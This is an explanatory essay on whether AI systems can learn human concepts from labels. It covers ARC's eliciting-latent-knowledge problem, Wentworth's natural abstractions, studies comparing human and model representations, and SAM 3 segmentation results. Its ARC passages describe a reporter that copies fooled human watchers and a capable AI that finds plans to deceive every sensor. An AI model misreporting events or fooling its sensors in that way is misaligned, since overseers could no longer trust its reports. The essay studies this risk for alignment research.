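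Defenders of the essay reply that this proves little, because a model trained to give answers people rate highly will give such answers, whatever it might do with more power. The critics respond that the model can't do this without having learned where people draw the line. The defenders think a superintelligence would know what people mean, and that the main difficulty was always making it act on that knowledge.

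The critics have the better case about what machines can learn. The essay describes the central problem as communicating the boundaries of categories, and language models have learned many vague boundaries from examples. Even a perfect smile recogniser could make a bad goal, as Yudkowsky also argues, but that is a separate objection.

The molecular smiley is no longer a good test, because people have discussed it online for years and language models have probably been trained on the answer. Language models also learn from text in which people explain their reasons, which gives them far more information than faces labelled "smile" or "not a smile". Captions give segmenters some of this information, but captions like "a dog on a sofa" seldom explain why something counts as a dog.

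### More views and better-informed labels

A robot can often tell a printed dog from a real one by moving. Suppose it moves half a metre to one side while facing a dog whose nose is 2 metres away and whose tail is 2.6 metres away. The nose shifts by about 14 degrees in the robot's view and the tail by about 11. On a poster or screen 2 metres away, both would shift by about 14 degrees. A plush toy would pass this test, but a heat sensor would usually show that the toy is at room temperature.

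These measurements help only if they affect the training target. If annotators see a photograph and the model gets depth readings as well, the best predictor is

P(an annotator marks the pixel | photograph, depth) = P(an annotator marks the pixel | photograph)

The depth readings make no difference because the annotators never saw them. An ideal model would learn to ignore them and keep labelling a convincing poster of a dog as a dog. Correcting this requires labels from someone who knows more than the photograph shows, such as the person who put up the poster.

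ARC considered a similar idea for the vault. A person would operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the camera, and then label what had really happened. A reporter that copied the watchers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could still pass by learning to reason like a person who has checked for every trick that people can think of. It would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. This objection is serious if a superhuman AI is running the vault, but it matters much less for posters and plush toys, which their owners understand completely.

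ARC also thinks using many independent sensors is sensible, but doesn't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. An ordinary home robot doesn't search for ways to fool its camera, but it may start to if it chooses actions to get a high score from its segmenter.

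In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would favour the truthful reporter, and received 197 proposals. One was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answer when the events have hardly changed. In its example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in its place. If the screen goes up slowly, a person watching can see it. If the thief is a little faster on each attempt, the screen eventually goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has hardly changed.

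The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that a small change inside the predictor might represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stored facts as sentences, adding "not" to one could reverse its meaning. The direct translator would then change its answer suddenly, and the penalty might favour the wrong reporter. Because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, this possibility is enough for it to reject the proposal, but it doesn't show that the penalty would fail with an ordinary network.

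### Extending a concept safely

A later response to ARC's report argues that no automatic method can extend human labels to new cases with a guarantee of safety. It describes a hypothetical method that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always answers "yes" correctly for at least one case beyond its training data. People could add that case to the data and run the method again. If this worked every time, it could eventually cover every case, including ones where the right answer depends on what people value. The labels contained no information about those values, so the response concludes that such a method probably does not exist.

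In one example from the discussion, a surgical robot replaces a pet dog's body with its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. The same change wouldn't harm a diamond, so a system that had learned "healthy" and "in the vault" from ordinary cases would have to treat the two differently. Much of this is a matter of fact, however, since a system that understood digestion could predict that the dog would starve.

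Critics of the argument think its assumptions are too strong. No method can be completely certain. If errors were independent, a method that was 99% reliable in each round would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without one. Repeating the method also adds no information beyond the first labels and the method's own assumptions. And it could keep finding new cases forever without reaching the difficult ones. The response has no formal proof, by its own account.

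Another suggestion is to let the system report that a case is ambiguous. A robot could then choose only actions that clearly keep the dog safe. This is the most useful reply to the Schiavo case, because it doesn't require the labels to settle what people haven't decided. The system must still recognise when the labels can't settle a case, and according to the response, this also takes some knowledge of human values.

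Suppose the family buys a robot dog that whimpers when left alone, and the children grow attached to it. Masks and captions made before such toys existed can't determine whether "keep the dog safe" applies to it, but a segmenter prompted with "dog" will still return a score. SAM 3's annotators could reject phrases they were unsure about, so the model was probably trained on few ambiguous examples.

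## Could a model already hold the concept that labels point to?

A model may already have some concept of a dog before it is trained on masks and captions. John Wentworth argues that a model trained to predict the world will already represent many of the things people have words for, so labels only need to show which of those things people mean. One reviewer of his argument imagines a stranger who speaks another language and points to two power outlets. Onlookers would take the stranger to mean power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from, because "power outlet" is the concept that comes to mind first.

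### Trees in a simulation and in a network

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but none of its variables stands for a tree, so a programmer would still have to find the trees among the molecules. By contrast, many neural networks, across a range of architectures and datasets, have something simple that responds to trees, such as a single neuron or one direction in the space of their internal activity.

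Wentworth's explanation is that a network has too little capacity to track everything. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make almost no difference to anything far away, because noise in between wipes out their effects. A short summary of the tree keeps nearly everything that helps to predict distant things, including other trees. A network needs such a summary, although the simulation doesn't. Wentworth calls the summary a natural abstraction.

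*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research, defines the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is right, a network and a person could learn the concept "dog" independently, since both have to predict a world with dogs in it.

The reviewer with the power outlets partly agrees, but thinks both the world and the learner's inductive bias matter. Brains and image networks both tend to learn patterns that recur and whose parts are close together in space. Neither seems to have the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", though people can form it if they try. On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree.

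### A window for the labels

Any set of labels is only a proxy for what people want, so a learner that fits the labels perfectly has learned the proxy. To avoid this, Wentworth proposes starting with a model that already has the right concept and then training it on labels. The model can then score well by using that concept. For this to work, the labels have to be good enough to single out the concept, but too noisy for the model to do better by predicting how the labellers behave. Wentworth concedes that labels meeting both conditions may not exist.

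Whether it does depends on what kind of mistakes the labellers make. In the earlier example, annotators labelled 50 of 1,000 plush toys as dogs. A model that knows a toy from a dog, and allows for a 5% error rate, has an average cross-entropy loss of

−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 ≈ 0.20

If the 50 mistakes were random slips, no other rule would predict the labels on new pictures better than the model's own concept of a dog. If the mistakes were instead on the most lifelike toys, a model could bring its loss close to zero by predicting which toys people mistake for dogs.

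The mistakes left in segmentation datasets are probably mostly ones that annotators share, because developers remove random slips with training, repeated checks and majority votes. SAM 3's developers also trained AI verifiers to predict annotators' verdicts, so part of the system is designed to model the labelling process. These shared mistakes may do little damage for ordinary dogs in plain view, where annotators are nearly always right.

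A reader similarly objected that a model good enough to represent what people value would also represent what various groups say about values, and that labels based on what people say would fit the latter better. Wentworth agreed, and said this was the main reason his estimate for the second step of the argument was low.

### What the three probabilities refer to

Trees are the easy case in the essay, and its probabilities concern human values:

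| Estimate in 2020 | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|
| About 70% | A broad class of systems trained to predict will have a simple internal representation of human values |
| 10–20% | Given such a representation, training on labels or feedback leads to an aligned system |
| About 10% | The whole path works in the short term (perhaps half that in the long term) |

The last figure is roughly the product of the other two, since 0.7 × 0.15 is about 0.1.

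Wentworth later wrote that almost everyone had misread the first estimate. The misreading is understandable, because the essay attaches the 70% to "human values". He had meant that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. The inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He raised this estimate to at least 85% and left the 10–20% unchanged. He was much less sure about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does.

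*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) also gives a 10–20% chance to the opposite view, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that AI systems will use concepts alien to humans where it matters. It suggests that, if this view is right, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system.

### When one model's concept translates into another's

The 2020 essay gives an intuition for why concepts might match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when they must. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature of a gas. The theorem concerns two models, A and B, and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. It has three conditions:

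- Agreement: both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: each model's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that once the latent is known, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
- Redundancy: A's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature nearly meets the last two conditions for two distant portions of gas in a sealed container. Measuring either portion gives the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

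When all three conditions hold, A's latent is a function of B's latent, whatever latent B uses, because A's latent is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and everything they share has to pass through B's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no latent without these properties has this guarantee.

The result survives small errors. If the amount of uncertainty about A's latent that remains after seeing either observable is at most ε_red, and the error in B's mediation is ε_med, then

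uncertainty about A's latent, given B's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

One of the two ε_red terms drops out if one observable settles A's latent exactly.

Captioned photographs meet these conditions poorly. Let X₁ be the photograph, X₂ its caption, and A's latent whether the photograph shows a dog. Suppose 20 in 100 photographs clearly show a dog, and captions mention a dog in 15 of those 20 cases and never otherwise. Someone who has seen neither the photograph nor the caption has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the dog. Someone who reads only the caption still has 0.27 bits on average, because a photograph captioned "Sunday at home" may or may not show a dog. So even if B's latent mediated perfectly, the theorem would allow more than a third of the original uncertainty to remain.

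The agreement condition is also a problem, because it requires the models to predict the same distribution of photographs and captions. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, SAM 3 learns to produce masks, and nobody has shown that either makes the same predictions as a person.

The guarantee is also too weak for the 2020 argument. It means that A's latent is some function of B's, but that function need not be simple. B could use the entire photograph as its latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition, and the dog would be as hard to find there as in the pixels. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents directly, since these are the smallest variables that meet the condition, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

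Other data would suit the theorem better. If two cameras film the same dog, either view reveals most of the information about its size, colour and position. But the latent the two views share is closer to "this dog here" than to the category "dog". One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a biased die rolled 1,000 times, is a better comparison for the category. The first 500 rolls and the second 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias. Two large batches of dogs would likewise give nearly the same picture of what dogs are like, although someone has to decide which animals go into the batches.

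### Which of the three is the odd one out?

Experiments can partly test whether people and models share object concepts. In a common test, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied the same test to neural networks. A program compares the model's vectors for each pair of pictures, finds the most similar pair and counts the remaining picture as the model's choice. If the similarities are 8 for dog and wolf, 5 for dog and sofa, and 2 for wolf and sofa, the sofa counts as the model's choice. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

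Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this test in the research behind Google DeepMind's map of animals, food and furniture described earlier. They collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of question. Some compared broadly different things, some drew fine distinctions inside one category, and some tested where a category ends. The team then scored several vision models against the majority's answers, before and after training them to imitate human judgements:

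| Type of question | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model can beat the last column for the same reason that SAM 3's AI verifiers could beat individual annotators.

The first column is the most relevant to Wentworth's argument because it measures what models had learned before anyone trained them on human judgements. They did well on category boundaries but badly on broad groupings. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. So a model may have something close to the concept "lizard" without the concept "animal", and a robot told to keep animals safe would need both.

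Even the good boundary scores don't show that the concepts came from prediction alone, because the models that came close to human agreement had trained on category labels or on matching pictures with text. Other models scored lower, including one trained to write captions, which scored 70.4%.

The alignment method gives Wentworth's argument somewhat better support. To make a teacher model, the researchers took a model trained on pictures and text and applied only a linear transformation to its vectors, which can reweight and mix what the vectors contain but can't add information about the picture. The teacher matched human choices 61.7% of the time on a standard test where the estimated ceiling was 66.7%, so the information needed to predict those choices was already in the vectors, in a fairly accessible form. The researchers then used the teacher's judgements on a large collection of photographs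 to train the other models. After this training, those models were better at learning a category from one labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is roughly what Wentworth's argument predicts, because labels should help more when a model's concepts already resemble people's.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that the similarity patterns of different models typically correlated with each other at only 0.2 to 0.5 before any fitting to human odd-one-out choices. After fitting, they looked much more alike. A high score after fitting can therefore reflect the human data as much as the original model.

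The test also treats similarity as fixed, but people's judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out. Given a dog, a wolf and a cat, a person may pick the wolf as the odd one out when thinking about pets and the cat when thinking about zoology. Muttenthaler and colleagues say their models leave out context, as well as differences between individuals and cultures.

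Language models seem to group objects in human-like ways as well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. They used 66 dimensions to summarise each of three sets of choices, made by people, a language model and a model that also takes images. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related", were easy to interpret, and the models' results aligned strongly with the human ones. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human groupings from that text rather than found them in the world.

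### Do separately trained models converge?

If natural abstractions exist, models trained separately should also come to resemble each other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is a strong version of this idea. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared one, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models to see what the models have in common. They reduced each model's similarity patterns to 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for food and another for striped things. They then scored each dimension from 0 to 1 on how consistently it appeared in the other models.

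When people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, they could not interpret 78% of the dimensions least shared between models, compared with only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by object or concept. This is good evidence that models converge on things people recognise. Neither a model's size nor its architecture explained how much it shared with the others.

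The convergence is far from complete, though. The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeat runs of the same model typically reached 0.84, and the unshared dimensions mattered just as much to how each model organised its pictures. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices correctly 42% of the time, and the other half 37%; guessing would be right 33% of the time. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects. Some of the agreement may come from the people who chose the tasks and the photographs.

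Evidence for convergence between pictures and text is more disputed. The original study used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted the items on both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with much larger collections. The share of entries on both lists fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million, which is still far above chance.

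With few items to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car in both models. With millions, it is a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model, so agreement between the two drops. Pairs of vision models didn't show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

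This result weakens Wentworth's claim less than it weakens the Platonic hypothesis, because a segmenter prompted with "dog" mostly needs the broad category. But the hard cases for a home robot, such as a lifelike toy, depend on details.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that model size had inflated many similarity scores. When they corrected for this, the trend towards overall similarity mostly disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues think this remainder is the same coarse agreement, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand is not a fine-grained test. They also found that agreement levels off in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it keeps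 improving if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, agreement between vision and language models stayed well below agreement between models of the same kind.

Similar geometry doesn't prove that two models use a concept in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers used a subset of words to fit a rotation from a text-only model to a vision-language model. They then took the direction that makes the text-only model more likely to produce a given word, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image's representation in the vision-language model. The vision-language model then identified a different object in that region and nowhere else. This is some of the best evidence that two models can share a usable concept of an object, though the vision-language model had also learned from text.

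The kind of training data may matter more than scale. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that models of a certain type, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof requires each training pair to consist of two observations of one scene. This requirement resembles the redundancy condition, and it suggests that a robot with several views of a dog is more likely to learn a shared concept than a model with one photograph and a vague caption.

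### Concepts that depend on what people care about

The evidence so far concerns objects, and "dog" may be a natural abstraction while "good for the dog" is not. In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why with two poisons. One destroys a kidney. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with a hospital's help. People call only the second one fatal, although both destroy an organ and predicting their effects doesn't require putting them in different categories. People separate them because they care much more about the brain.

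Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. "Harm to the dog" seems to be one. Trimming a dog's claws and docking its tail both remove part of the dog, and owners agree that the first is harmless but disagree about the second. A model could know every physical effect of docking and still not know whether the family considers it harmful.

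He also argues that an ordinary object category can become unnatural when it is the goal itself. People usually judge a paperclip simply by whether it holds papers together. Someone who valued paperclips for their own sake would have to decide whether a molecule-sized one counted, and no experiment could settle that. If dogs are among the things a robot is supposed to protect, the same question could arise about the children's robot dog. Wentworth's claim that the inputs to human values are natural is therefore strongest for familiar cases.

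Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less about everyday objects than Wentworth's 2024 essay suggests. Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones where they serve purely to predict nature, and gave electrons as an example. He expected less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for concepts that refer to the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He thinks human values depend heavily on this last kind. The studies of object pictures can't settle the disagreement because they test the area where both men expect overlap.

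Another participant in that discussion replied that anything that predicts people well needs to represent their values, because values affect what people do. This is plausible, but people's stated values often differ from the ones their behaviour suggests, and an accurate predictor would represent both. A model that learned from enough text about dogs and their owners might have one concept of a dog's welfare that fits what owners say, another that fits what they do, and a third that fits what a vet would advise. A few examples labelled "good for the dog" could be consistent with all three.

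## Do the categories hold up on unfamiliar images?

Most tests of shared concepts use clear photographs of everyday objects, but a home robot will also see the family's dog at night, in a Halloween costume or halfway inside a cardboard box. Images are off-distribution if they are unlike the ones a model trained on. Segmenters trained on human labels do very well on some off-distribution images and badly on others, and much depends on whether the image or the word is unfamiliar.

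### Finding objects in artificial scenes

Researchers in object-centric learning try to build models that divide scenes into objects without human masks. Most of these models use slots, vectors that each come to represent one part of the picture. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) describes the standard method. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and a fixed number of slots, typically seven, compete for those features over several rounds. If one slot takes most of a dog's head, less of it is left for the others. The model then tries to reconstruct the picture, or its features, from the slots alone. This rewards slots that each summarise a coherent region, which researchers hope will be an object.

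In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmenters have largely solved this part of the problem. They compared both kinds of model on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows 3D scans of real objects on a detailed background, with 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. For each true object, they found the model's mask that overlapped it most, then averaged these overlaps.

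On MOVi-E, the best slot-based model had a mean best overlap of 29.9%. HQES, a class-agnostic segmenter trained on about 151,000 images with human masks, reached 63.8%, and SAM reached 69.7%. The gap between the slot-based models and HQES was smaller on a measure that ignores background pixels, where the best slot-based models scored 71.1 and HQES scored 87.2. So the slot-based models often grouped an object's pixels correctly but included some background with them.

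This is good evidence that outlines learned from human masks carry over to artificial scenes. The comparison with slot-based models is unfair, because those models had to find objects without being shown any masks. Rubinstein and colleagues see little reason to insist on that restriction, since babies don't learn from still pictures alone but also use movement and depth. The test also doesn't measure whether the models can name objects, and the scanned objects look realistic, so the scenes are unfamiliar mainly in how they are put together.

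### Classifying one object at a time

Good outlines might also help a model recognise objects in unexpected places. The classifier mentioned earlier, which identified wolves by the snow behind them, would have to rely on the animal if someone removed the snow. Rubinstein and colleagues built a procedure called OCCAM to test this idea.

A segmenter first divides the picture into masks. OCCAM discards masks that are tiny or broken into many pieces, as well as those spread around the picture's edges, which are probably background. For each remaining mask, it paints everything outside the mask grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges the result. CLIP then classifies each crop. Finally, OCCAM picks the mask most likely to show the main object and uses CLIP's answer for that one.

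The researchers tested OCCAM on pictures with misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds has land birds pasted onto water and water birds pasted onto land, and UrbanCars similarly mismatches city and country cars with their backgrounds. ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other categories, and the part of ImageNet-D they used has AI-generated pictures of things like plates in a swimming pool. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they report accuracy on the hardest combination of object and background.

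| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, whole picture | OCCAM, mask chosen by certainty | OCCAM, mask chosen using the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

In the last column, OCCAM picks the mask for which CLIP gives the highest probability to the correct label. A real system can't do this because it doesn't know the correct label, but Rubinstein and colleagues wanted to find out how well the method could work if choosing the mask were not a problem. Picking masks this way could overstate the method's accuracy by favouring any mask that happened to produce the right answer, so they checked it on Waterbirds. It picked something other than the bird in only five of 100 sampled pictures, and using the true bird masks gave a similar accuracy of 96.7%.

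The middle column is closer to what a real system could do. Five versions of CLIP classify each masked picture, and OCCAM chooses the mask on which their predictions are least spread out. Choosing masks this way still helps on three of the tests, but on ImageNet-9 it does worse than leaving the background in. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that choosing the relevant object is still a key challenge.

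Choosing which masks to use is harder in a home, because a living room has no single main object. A robot told to protect the dog needs the dog's mask, while one told to vacuum needs the masks of everything on the floor. The robot can select a mask with a text prompt such as "dog", but then it depends on the segmenter to match the word to the right object.

Backgrounds also explain only part of why models are less accurate on unfamiliar images. On the CounterAnimals dataset, CLIP was 15.0 percentage points more accurate on animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, than on the same species elsewhere, such as polar bears on dirt. Removing the backgrounds with HQES's masks reduced the gap to 8.5 points. The researchers suspect that the photographs of animals in unusual surroundings are simply harder to classify.

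### Slots after segmenters

Researchers who responded in 2026 mostly accepted that finding objects is a poor test of object-centric learning, but they disagreed about whether slots are still useful. Singh and colleagues connected slot-based models to language models and asked them questions about pictures. Their best model had seven slots, while DINOv2, an image encoder, supplied 196 vectors per picture. On a test of whether particular objects were present, the slot-based model scored 82.1% and DINOv2 scored 82.0%. On more varied questions, the scores were 53.9% and 57.8%.

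*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with more critical conclusions. When locating an object from a description, the language model scored 65.5 with DINOv2's ordinary features and at most 43.9 with slots. Using up to 144 slots didn't close the gap with ordinary features in question-answering tests. The researchers also averaged DINOv2's features inside each region that one slot-based model had found. These averages generally worked better than the slots, so the slots had lost information about the objects as well as dividing the scene imperfectly.

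In *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) start from human masks instead and train an encoder to represent each masked object. They cut objects out and paste them into other pictures, so the encoder can't rely on a dog's usual surroundings to represent the dog. Their encoder did better than other encoders trained on the same photographs at tracking objects, classifying pictures and recognising the same object again.

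There is also evidence that models trained to outline objects learn other things about them. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) trained SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans, then examined the 256 numbers it stores for each object it segments. Those numbers contained information about the type of cancer, although nobody had trained the model to distinguish types.

### Familiar words and specialised ones

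SAM 3 works well on unfamiliar styles of picture when the prompt uses ordinary words. Its score is almost the same on COCO's photographs (56.4) as on COCO-O's cartoons, paintings and sketches (55.7). Grounding DINO's score drops from 45.7 to 35.3. OWLv2 scores 38.2 on COCO and 42.4 on COCO-O. Training it partly on LVIS, which uses COCO's photographs, raised its COCO score to 46.1 but lowered its COCO-O score to 23.9.

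Captions seem to be an important reason for SAM 3's stability. Carion and colleagues trained versions with different image encoders and the same separate text encoder. The version with SAM 3's usual image encoder, which had learned from captions, scored 39.6 on COCO-O, compared with 31.9 for DINOv2 and 22.0 for the encoder from SAM 2. Web captions use the word "dog" for paintings and cartoons as well as photographs, so an encoder trained on them has probably seen the same word with many styles of picture.

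SAM 3 does much worse on RF100-VL, a collection of specialised datasets. It scores 15.2 without examples and 36.5 after training on ten examples. This training left out the part of the loss that rewards accurate masks, and the test evaluates boxes, so the improvement came from finding the right things rather than tracing them more accurately. The researchers used each dataset's labels as prompts without rewording them, which may explain some of the initial difficulty.

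Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal pictures. They consider concepts inherently harder to carry over to new domains than the ability to outline objects without naming them. That ability let people use the first two versions of SAM on many kinds of image.

Their training experiments on food support this. They started with existing public datasets, then added either synthetic data, which used ordinary phrases from captions, or the high-quality data, which also included specialised food terms. They tested the resulting models on both kinds of phrase:

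| Training data | Ordinary phrases: presence | Ordinary phrases: masks | Food terms: presence | Food terms: masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 0.45 | 47.7 | 0.45 | 45.4 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.64 | 53.6 | 0.51 | 59.6 |
| Public and high-quality | 0.71 | 57.1 | 0.77 | 68.9 |

On food terms, the synthetic data improved the masks by 14.2 points, about 60% of the 23.5-point improvement from the high-quality data. It improved the models' judgments of whether the food was present by only 0.06, about 19% of the 0.32 improvement from the high-quality data. On ordinary phrases, the synthetic data produced nearly three-quarters of the high-quality data's improvement in judging presence. So training without specialised food terms taught the models a good deal about outlining food, but little about when those terms apply. These were small training runs, and the high-quality data also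 had better labels.

In the experiment described earlier, Carion and colleagues withheld the food data from SAM 3 and its AI verifiers, then used both to label food pictures. Their method also depends on the difference between outlining an object and naming it. For a specialised term, they looked up a broader concept that SAM 3 already handled well and used that to get the masks. To label kefir, for instance, they might have prompted the model with "drink". An AI verifier then rejected masks that didn't fit the specialised term. A model trained on the resulting labels eventually did better than the system that had produced them, though it also had high-quality data on other subjects.

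This suggests that a developer can teach a segmenter many new names without asking people to draw new masks. Doing so requires a broader concept that already covers the new thing and a verifier that can already apply the new word correctly. Both are likely to exist for a food, but there may be neither for a rare disease on a scan.

### Medical scans, eyes and infrared

Independent tests on medical images mostly find the same weakness. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that SAM 3 was inconsistent when prompted with medical terms alone. When the researchers also drew a box around the target, the masks improved greatly and were sometimes better than those from models trained for the task. The box gives SAM 3 the target's location, so the result depends less on how well the model has learned what the term means.

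*Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) compared text prompts with an example image, and text alone gave the worst results on every dataset in that comparison. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) found that SAM 3 returned nothing for "iris" or "sclera" (the white of the eye). With visual prompts, it could segment both, and it outlined the sclera better than SAM 2 did. "Iris" isn't an obscure word, so the problem may be pairing it with close-up pictures of eyes.

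Further training can repair much of this. *Medical SAM3* (2026), which describes a version of SAM 3 retrained on medical images, reports that the original failed badly when asked to find polyps, small growths in the bowel. The retrained version had Dice scores of 87.9% and 86.1% on two polyp datasets it hadn't trained on. The Dice score is 1 minus the Dice loss described earlier. Results were weaker for breast cancer tissue, where retraining raised the score from 16.3% to 43.8%, so the model still got much of the tissue wrong.

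Infrared images can make objects hard to outline. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), models in the SAM family remain limited at finding small targets because infrared images have strong noise, weak texture and low contrast, and the targets cover very few pixels. Having the right label doesn't help a model if the target barely differs from its background. A robot that uses a heat camera at night could have similar trouble finding a dog lying on a warm floor.

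Naming errors are also common in ordinary rooms. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave SAM 3's unaltered masks on ADE20K the correct categories, which raised the average overlap by 47.2 points. When they instead supplied perfect outlines and used SAM 3's choice of categories, the score fell below SAM 3's unaided score. In one picture, SAM 3's mask had 93.2% overlap with a cushion, but the model labelled it a "pillow".

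Many people would accept "pillow", so the 47.2 points probably include some names that are wrong only by ADE20K's conventions. Zhu and colleagues trained a small addition to SAM 3 using lists of what each picture contained, without masks. This raised the average overlap by 20.8 points across three benchmarks of everyday, street and aerial pictures. When a language model wrote the lists, the gain was 16.8 points. The training corrects real mistakes, but it also teaches SAM 3 which word a particular dataset uses.

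### Masks for things that aren't there

A robot can also go wrong by finding something that isn't in the picture. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Pixels to Concepts* with 2,146 pictures in which an AI image editor had changed an object's surface, surroundings or material but kept its outline. They gave each segmenter a true name for the object and a false one that the edit made plausible. At least two of three human reviewers had to agree that each edit was reliable and the names were valid. Nobody had adjusted the pictures to exploit a particular segmenter.

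| What the edit changed | Example | False name | SAM 3 accepts false names | With a GPT-5.5 agent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A suitcase with giraffe markings | "giraffe" | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Surroundings | A teddy bear in the snow | "polar bear" | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Material | An aeroplane shape made of cloud | "real airplane" | 66.3% | 29.2% |
| All edits | | | 21.2% | 13.5% |

SAM 3 did fairly well when only the surface or surroundings had changed. It did much worse when the material had changed, and its answers about whether a name applied were then worse than guessing. In 37.8% of these cases, it failed to find the object under its true name and also accepted the false one. When SAM 3 accepted a false name, its mask nearly always covered the edited object, so an accurate-looking outline didn't show that the name was right.

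The false names for objects shown in a changed material often include a word like "real" or "living". Without that word, many people would call a crystal dove a dove, and some of SAM 3's training data also labels statues and drawings as the things they depict. SAM 3 seems to respond to "dove" and give too little weight to "living". A robot prompted with "living dog" might still treat a lifelike statue as a dog.

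Checking the masks with a language model reduced false detections overall but slightly increased them when the surroundings had changed. The pictures were edited to be misleading, so the table doesn't give SAM 3's error rate in an ordinary home.

*VIGIL* (2026) gives a rougher idea of SAM 3's errors on common objects. The researchers sampled 20 images from each of five product categories, including cars and electronics, and compared SAM 3's boxes with ones they had drawn by hand. Every box was right in 52 images, and at least one was wrong in 45. This is a strict standard, since one wrong box counts against the whole image, and some of the images were AI-generated.

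### Wrong boundary, wrong name or no settled answer

These results mix three kinds of failure that need different remedies. A segmenter can draw the wrong boundary, such as a mask that leaves out a dog's tail, or give the wrong name, such as labeling a statue of a dog as a living dog. The third kind occurs when people haven't settled the right answer, such as whether a mirror includes its frame or whether "keep the dog safe" covers a robot dog.

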